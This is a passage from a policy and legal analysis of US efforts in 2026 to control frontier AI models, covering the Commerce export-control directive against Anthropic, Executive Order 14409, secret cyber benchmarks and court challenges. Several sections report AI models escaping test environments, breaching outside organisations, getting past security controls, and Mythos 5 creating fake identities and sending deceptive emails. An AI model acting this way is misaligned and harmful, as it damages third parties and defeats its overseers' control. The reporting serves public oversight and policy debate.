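A November test by an Israeli security firm gave a different result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications and beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm did not test any Anthropic models, and finding flaws in a small web application is easier than attacking a modern browser. The test therefore strongly supports the letter's signatories on the kind of work in Amazon's report, but not on everything a Mythos-class model can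 do.

### What a gap of several months means for a delay

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January, and an open-weight model with the same cyber skills appears on 1 June. If officials delay the American model's public release through January but let banks and hospitals use it, those defenders get a month's head start on anyone who might jailbreak the public version. If the delay lasts past 1 June, attackers can download the open-weight model while honest customers still can't use the American one. A gap of about five months therefore supports a short delay with access for defenders and counts against a long one.

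A month's delay is less useful if the model's safeguards would have held, since attackers would have gained little from its release, or if another American company releases a similar model in February. On the other hand, a delay might also push back the Chinese model, since its developers would have no access to the American model to copy it. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

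In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". But a developer can keep working on its next model while officials review the last one, so a month's delay in sales need not shorten the lead by a month. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, the argument from competition would rule out any delay, however dangerous the model.

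China's own policy may also weaken the argument. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model. But earlier open-weight models remain in circulation, and CrowdStrike, an American security company, found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

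Sudden bans might also drive customers to foreign suppliers. A company that built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model in an evening. Nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded to its own computers, which is a sensible reason to prefer open weights, but there is little evidence that this has moved many customers so far. The House report found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy and attributed their adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise stresses that the open alternative is cheaper, so those customers might have switched without any export control.

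### Conditions on what a model may say

An official who can block a release can ask for something in return for allowing it. Loesel warns that a government might start by requiring safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later one might ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where platforms had to register their algorithms from 2022 and developers of public generative AI services had to pass security assessments from 2023. He says regulators gradually began to withhold approval until models conformed to "core socialist values".

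Sacks made a similar prediction after the Democrats won Congress in November. According to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account from Freedom Bunker, he expects them to create a federal AI department whose staff would demand changes to a model over "disinformation" before approving it.

China has no independent courts to stop its regulators from adding conditions. An American statute could limit officials to listed dangers such as cyberattacks, and a developer could challenge a demand about political content under the First Amendment. But an official who dislikes a model's politics could cite a fault in its cyber safeguards instead. Secret criteria would make such a pretext hard to expose, so Loesel's argument is stronger against a classified standard than against a published one.

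Leaving the law as it is would not remove the danger. The government stopped Fable 5 without an approval statute. Axios reported that one person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not cross the White House. Published accounts of the June talks describe demands about cyber safeguards, not political content, but a future administration could use the same pressure to make either kind of demand. Anyone who fears Loesel's outcome therefore has reason to want Congress to limit the powers officials already have.

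### The break-ins of summer 2026

Developers' own testing went badly wrong in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents went rogue and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that by late August, AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organisations. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which its models got past security controls and attacked outside websites.

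This seriously weakens the claim that developers know their models best. A company judges a model largely by how it behaves in tests, and these companies did not foresee what their models would do during testing. Outsiders may know even less, but the developers' knowledge was not enough to protect other people's systems.

Government testers did not prevent the break-ins either, although CAISI had testing agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. This is weak support for developer control, because the agreements gave CAISI no power over the companies' internal tests. A better example for its defenders is Kimi K3, which broke out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. The escape shows that government laboratories can lose control of a model too. A veto over public releases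 would not have prevented an escape during testing. To prevent one, officials would need some power over how companies use models internally, which the FRONTIER Act would give them in an emergency.

Sacks would make developers pay for such failures. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union has strengthened liability, and from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to spend more on preventing one. This incentive is weaker when victims cannot trace an attack to a model, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

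Sacks and Ball disagree about what developers should get for accepting oversight. In an interview relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026), Sacks says safety is a basic duty and companies should not ask for exemption from liability in exchange. He supports audits if the auditors are truly independent. Ball would offer partial protection from lawsuits because his scheme is voluntary and developers need a reason to join. Under his plan, someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model might be unable to sue its developer, so a careless certifier could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

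## What existing law lets the executive order

No American statute gives the president or his departments a general power to approve or recall AI models. The Commerce Department instead based its 12 June directive on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. But Anthropic never sent customers Fable 5 itself; they typed questions and received answers over the internet. The directive's legality depends largely on whether that exchange counts as an export.

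Before the directive became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) and Rozenshtein, a law professor, both identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. The Act is the Commerce Department's main authority over products with civilian and military uses. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Act and the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

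### From a prompt to an export

A company needs an export licence only if four conditions hold:

1. The product is an "item", meaning a commodity, software or technology.
2. The company exports the item, either by sending it abroad or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.
3. A rule or an official notice requires a licence for that item, destination, user or use.
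4. No exception applies, such as the one for published material.

The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A blueprint for a controlled machine qualifies because an engineer needs it to build the machine. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, since it can write instructions for a cyberattack but is not a set of instructions. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. It adds that the Commerce Department had never treated a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

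A release to a foreign person inside the United States, called a deemed export, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, because an engineer who learns to make a controlled chip in California can take that knowledge home. Anthropic used the phrase "foreign national" in its public statement, but the legal term "foreign person" is narrower because it excludes lawful permanent residents. A German engineer could therefore legally have kept using Fable 5 with a green card, but not with a temporary work visa.

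Whether a chatbot user receives controlled technology depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein considers controls on the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

The law applies most readily to model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model. But a control on weights would not restrict ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, who Rozenshtein warns may include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries officials.

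A single output can also qualify as technology. Another Just Security article argues that the definition depends on what information enables, not on who or what wrote it, so a missile guidance schematic is controlled even if an AI model produced it. This is a good argument for controlling a particular dangerous answer, but it gives less support to the June directive, which also stopped foreigners from making harmless requests of Fable 5, such as asking for a recipe. Commerce would have to defend so broad a ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

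The legal authority to control access is the most doubtful, though access is what the directive covered. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, according to Mayer Brown. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, according to Harvard Law Review, it explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Fable 5 users don't see the model's weights or design.

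The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers copied its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to the technology, giving access to the model might count as releasing that technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The comparison supports access for foreigners inside the United States more than for those overseas, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

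The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to bring foreign remote access under export control. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that existing law does not cover such access. A vote in one chamber is weaker evidence than the department's opinions, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about powers an agency may already have.

Even if access to a model counts as an export, the Harvard Law Review sees a "plausible out" for Anthropic in the exception for software that is already widely disseminated. But Anthropic could hardly combine this with its best argument, that customers never receive the model, because that would mean the company has not disseminated it. The exception is much more useful to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, so export control law is weakest for models that nobody can recall.

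### What was routine about the letter

An is-informed letter takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comments. BIS has regularly sent these letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve the letters.

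In June, Anthropic was to apply for a licence through BIS's usual online portal and mention the letter in a box for additional information, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Unless BIS granted a licence, the ban would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. The 2018 Act allows criminal penalties of up to $1 million for each wilful violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which helps explain why a company would comply before disputing the order.

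### What was new about it

Letters to chip companies usually concern named customers or a particular country. Lutnick's letter required a licence for "any destination worldwide" and for any foreign person "wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching from transfers of technology to "mere usage".

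It could also affect companies that had never dealt with BIS. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that an American company might make a deemed export if its internal software passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. The employee might not know which model had answered.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither easily supports an order this broad. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It plainly allows a letter to a single company, but it is about particular countries, and the letter also covers people such as Canadian programmers. The department could answer that Chinese intelligence officers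 can use Canadian accounts to conceal their identity, but they can also use American accounts, and the letter did not restrict American users.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and these controls aren't limited to a few countries. They apply to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this identification process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

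Kessler's statement that is-informed letters need no interagency review is a reasonable answer under section 744.22, but not under section 4817. The department could have argued that the two provisions together supported the order, with section 744.22 allowing it to act quickly and section 4817 allowing the order to apply worldwide. A court might instead have required at least one of them to justify the whole order by itself.

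When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, Fox Business reported. He did not retract the department's position that export law covers online access, so a future secretary could send the same letter about another model.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control models through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list. The rule set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the figure the FRONTIER Act's sponsors later used, and exempted weights that a developer had already published.

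On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule, while Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded. The difference did not matter in June because Lutnick did not rely on the rule. The rule would not have applied to Fable 5's customers anyway, because it covered model weights and they received only the model's answers.

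A new rule on weights would probably be the easiest extension of export controls to defend in court, because companies could read the threshold in advance and weights are something a company can send abroad. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, its temporary category for items not yet on its permanent list, to publish the technical features that make a model sensitive. Neither rule would settle whether online access is an export.

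### Did the directive contradict Executive Order 14409?

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 of the order sets up the classified benchmarks and the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That wording covers only Section 3, so it is more limited than the ban on compulsory approval that the order seemed to impose.

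Section 3(c) limits the powers officials can claim under section 3, but it does not forbid licensing under another law. Lutnick's licence requirement rested on the Export Control Reform Act, so section 3(c) did not affect it.

Section 5(a) removes most of the remaining doubt by providing that nothing in the executive order impairs "the authority granted by law" to a department or its head. If the Act allowed the June letter, the order left that power intact. Section 5(a) also gives the department no new power, so it cannot make remote access an export if the Act does not treat it as one.

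Anthropic could not have enforced a more generous reading of the order in court, because under section 5(c) it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Trump could also have changed his order at any time, and he had personally authorised the export restriction.

The directive departed from the order's stated policy. Section 1 describes "working collaboratively with the private sector" and not stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The directive, sent to one company on a Friday evening, required a licence for every foreign user, which is hard to reconcile with either phrase. Kessler's warning in July that BIS had tools to use against companies that stayed outside the voluntary scheme departed further from the policy, because a standing threat makes the scheme less voluntary, whereas a one-off order in a claimed emergency need not. If BIS began sending letters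 mainly to punish companies for not joining, it would need authority from the 2018 Act, because section 3(c) stops it from claiming any under the scheme.

### The lawsuit and the limits on court review

One company did sue over the directive. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose firm that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed a complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

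Legion had a stronger case because it could argue that the letter directly barred its Canadian developers. If a customer with only American staff had sued, the government could have argued that Anthropic, not Lutnick, had decided to cut it off. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's claim that the department had exceeded both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law.

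Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped it once the department had lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July), so no judge ruled on its claims. An order that lasts 18 days will often end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

A company that sued over a longer order would have trouble winning on the statute alone. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts set aside arbitrary agency actions, but the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from that review. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, though the second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile maker on an export blacklist because the company had not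 shown that Commerce probably violated a clear command in the statute.

This weakens the arguments about cloud access. Ordinary review would have required the department to explain why it had abandoned its three advisory opinions, but under the narrower test, Lutnick might have won because the Act does not clearly exclude remote access. The missing interagency process may have been a better ground for challenge, because Congress had required that specific procedure.

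Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In June, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that they would reject the directive. It cited a separate dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which was still in force although some lawyers had expected it to fail in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record in that dispute "slim", but a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

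### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's property without due process of law, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes' warning by telephone and then a letter without technical evidence. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) also gives the 90-minute figure.

Anthropic's best precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it, even though the decision concerned national security. Anthropic could have asked for the same right, including access to Amazon's report if the government relied on it.

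The government would reply that Ralls lost property it already owned, whereas nobody has a constitutional right to export. In an emergency, officials may also act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. Anthropic's staff met the department's officials on the next working day, and the government could present that meeting as the hearing, though it is unclear how much evidence the staff saw.

A developer has a stronger due process claim over a product it already sells than over a model it has not released. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise legislators designing an approval system to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They consider due process a minor obstacle to such a system because it would have procedures built in, but the June directive had none built in. Even so, a developer that won on due process grounds would probably get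 reasons and a hearing, and officials could then reissue the order.

### Encryption and the First Amendment

In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and programmers challenged the rules as censorship. Three of their cases bear on AI models:

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to do | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | Export a disk of encryption source code that the government already let him export as a printed book | A district court upheld the controls because they were aimed at what the code did, not at the ideas in it, and refused to review the government's classification of the disk |
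| *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996) and *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) | Publish and discuss an encryption program called Snuffle | A district court and then an appeals panel treated source code as speech; the panel found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint |
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Post encryption programs on a website | An appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back to weigh the government's security interests |

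A prior restraint blocks speech before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials could refuse a licence without firm standards, time limits or prompt court review. The June directive had similar faults, since it applied "until further notice" and Lutnick published no standard for getting a licence.

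But *Bernstein* is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules before those judges reached a decision. Mark and Scher add that the ruling was narrow because it concerned academic software, and that courts have since considered how much a program communicates and how much it simply performs a function.

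Source code was a good candidate for First Amendment protection because programmers read it to learn from one another, whereas nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think it probably also protects text that people use a model to produce, although the model has no speech rights.

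The government's export theory is strongest for weights, but Fable 5's customers did not receive any. If the government argues that the model's answers are controlled technology, it is licensing text because of what the text tells people, which makes the free speech objection much stronger. It could still win that argument for answers that contain working attack code. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an appeals court accepted export licences for technical data so long as the data related directly to weapons. A ban on every answer to every foreign user is much broader than a licence requirement for such data.

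Foreigners overseas generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, but foreigners living in the United States can, and so can Anthropic. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept limits on online access to a model if the law sets out proper procedures. A licensing statute with deadlines and court review might therefore survive a free speech challenge that would defeat an order like Lutnick's.

### What officials can do without Congress

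The president could try the sanctions law instead of export controls. The Treasury has already used it to ban certain cloud services to Russia, so it fits online access better. But it requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction, and Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". Legion argued that Fable 5's outputs are such materials. Harvard Law Review considers the sanctions law an even weaker basis than export controls for banning access to a model worldwide.

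A narrower order would be easier to defend. The export regulations already bar American companies from providing services they know will support military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials could tell Anthropic that a particular customer is such a user and require it to close the account. This would address the danger Lutnick described only if officials could identify the customers.

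| Measure | Can the executive order it now? |
|---|---|
| Pre-release testing with the developer's consent | Yes, under existing agreements and Executive Order 14409 |
| Cutting off a known military-intelligence user in China or Russia | Very probably |
| A licence for sending unpublished weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff | Probably, especially through a published rule |
| A licence for all foreign use of a model online | Doubtful; Commerce claimed this power in June and no court has ruled on it |
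| A ban on use by Americans in the United States | Not under export control law |
| Government approval before every release | No; this would need a statute |

Procurement law and the Defense Production Act give the government other powers over companies, but neither creates a general system for approving model releases. Mark and Scher expect courts to require clear authorization from Congress before an agency sets up such a system, because of the system's economic importance. The bills introduced in July would provide some of that authority for emergencies.

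The executive can get around these limits by bargaining. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He could not have imposed a general duty to consult him on releases, but Anthropic needed his licence and so had a strong reason to promise something close to it.

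The June directive affected Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which models they use. If developers learn to check users' nationality reliably, they could obey an identical directive and still serve American customers. Officials who wanted a model off sale altogether would then need a different law.

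## How governments decide that a model is sensitive

Under Executive Order 14409, officials decide which models to examine by measuring each model's skill at cyberattacks against a classified standard, but the order does not let them stop a release. The European Union starts from a published figure for the computation used in training and lets the developer argue that the figure is misleading in its case. Each method can miss a dangerous model that the other would catch.

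### The procedure in the executive order

Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure with five parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a benchmark, a classified set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
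2. The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
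5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's director decides. The phrase "such a determination" directly follows a clause about setting the threshold. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold and "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model meets it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* and the Federation of American Scientists both assume that the director also makes the final decision on each model.

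Either way, an intelligence agency has the leading role, not a civilian body such as NIST, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Commerce Department, which contains NIST and CAISI, advises on the design of the benchmark, but the director does not have to consult it about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's summary for Congress, leaves Commerce off its list of the bodies responsible for the benchmark and the framework.

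The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model can break into computer networks, since its own staff break into foreign ones. But this work also gives it a conflict of interest, because it relies on undiscovered software flaws. The NSA may prefer to restrict access to a model that finds such flaws, even when wider access would help hospitals and banks repair their systems. The order partly guards against this by involving CISA, whose job is defence, but CISA's director only gives advice.

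### What the 30 days cover

The review period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gives the government access for 30 days and then trusted partners access for another 60, the public waits 90 days even though the government stayed within its limit.

This makes the order harder to compare with the draft that Trump rejected in May. The Machine Herald (2026), relaying a report by Axios, described that draft as a voluntary framework in which developers would share models at least 90 days before public release and also give some infrastructure providers access. The draft set a minimum wait before public release, while the final order gives the government at most 30 days of exclusive access before partners get the model. A developer and its partners could still take 90 days or more before releasing the model publicly.

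### No way to contest a designation

The order contains no appeal procedure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. A company might therefore learn that its model is above the threshold without learning which tests it passed or by how much. It could send its own results but could not know whether they addressed the government's concern.

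Designation leads only to an invitation to share the model, but the Center for American Progress describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only, and the head of the export control bureau has told Congress that he has tools to use against companies that stay outside. A developer that expects an export control letter if it leaves the scheme therefore has good reason to want a formal way to dispute its designation.

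### What a secret benchmark can measure

Officials have sound reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them, or to refuse them while still being able to do similar work. A detailed description of the tasks might also show attackers which techniques the government thinks AI has made practical.

Measuring capability directly also improves on the previous American approach. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model whose processing requirements corresponded roughly to a trillion parameters. That figure describes a model's size rather than its capability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government benchmark a "sturdier foundation" and describes it as the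 beginnings of a workable mandatory regime, even though Trump's order disclaims licensing.

A cyber benchmark covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but could not exploit a software flaw would not meet the order's definition. Results also depend on how testers run the benchmark. A model that fails a task after one attempt with no tools may succeed after 50 attempts with a debugger, so the threshold has little meaning unless officials also specify how much help and time the model gets.

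Models that act as agents, carrying out many steps without human direction, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that nobody has a standard process for testing how safely agents behave in real settings. For example, he said, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

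The UK AI Security Institute saw this kind of behaviour during its cyber tests in July. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers, so the results do not describe the products on sale. But a benchmark that recorded only whether a model reached its target would have missed these actions.

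The outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists wants could look for such gaps. The federation names four candidates that already work with the agencies involved: MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably find technical errors in the benchmark, but would be less suited to judging whether the NSA had set the threshold to serve its own interests.

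### The framework officials finished in August

The order required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies at the White House the next day but did not publish it, so the public knows its contents only from people who attended or heard about the briefing.

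Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the report is accurate, this definition, unlike the order's, leaves out open models and could cover biological or other dangers that a cyber benchmark does not measure. A company whose model leads in chemistry but trails in programming could not tell from this definition whether officials would consider the model covered.

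Other reported terms concern how the review works:

- Various administration officials conduct it, not a single agency.
- The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Access by "employees" is limited during the 30 days.
- Officials want models that are as close as possible to public release, not early versions.

Nolan reads the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. This would be a major restriction, because companies use unreleased models for research and programming. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government gets access to a model, so the limit may instead be meant to stop government employees from copying or misusing the model. The reported wording supports either interpretation.

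The preference for nearly finished models helps officials judge the product that customers will get, including its classifiers. An early version might lack planned safeguards, so reviewers could rate it as more dangerous than the finished model will be. But a developer that learns of a serious weakness 30 days before launch has little time to retrain the model and a strong incentive to settle for a quick fix.

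### Who has seen it

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave officials comments on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts can be true if the three companies saw an earlier draft but not the final text.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those at the meeting. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details. A company outside the process therefore has to decide whether to join without knowing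 the terms.

An official defended the decision by telling Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Others cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). In the same report, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sensible, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes, which office runs it or how a company can reply. Possible changes to the text are a weak excuse, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them.

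Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the agencies carrying out the framework cannot claim executive privilege, which protects some presidential communications. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

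The secrecy has also alarmed smaller developers. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, although a review under the order does not certify that a model is safe. Companies that release open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The framework reportedly provides that it does not restrict open models after their release.

In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said a voluntary arrangement "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right that Chinese developers had little reason to join, but that doesn't explain leaving out American developers who publish their weights, who could take part as easily as anyone else. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that the administration was already considering extending the arrangement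 to open models.

### The models officials have reviewed

Officials reviewed models case by case before the framework existed, and Forlini lists three instances. The government examined Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic after imposing export controls on them. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it.

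The conditions of these reviews differed because only Anthropic needed officials to lift a ban. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico in June that the Trump administration had hired no experts to prepare for such decisions and was running an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan's criticism may be partisan, but officials had published no standard they could have used to refute it.

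Semafor expected the framework to follow the reviews already under way. If it does, companies may at least get a consistent procedure. The public may not see the results, because the order does not require anyone to announce a designation. A developer that says it shared a model with the government may have received a designation, a finding that the model fell below the threshold, or only informal comments.

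### CAISI's loss of standing

CAISI was the part of the government most likely to explain a judgement in public. In June the White House told it to stop publishing reports on advanced models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, adds that testing continued but the results stayed inside the government.

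The halt apparently did not cover everything, since NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. That report is useful, but it covers a Chinese competitor's model, so it doesn't let the public check what officials think of American products. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing reports, according to AP.

The government could publish a model's overall results while withholding dangerous details. AP compares AI testing with the work of the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. Unlike crash data, a detailed account of a successful cyberattack might help someone cause harm. But a report could include the number of attacks a model completed, and how that compared with earlier models, without explaining how to carry them out.

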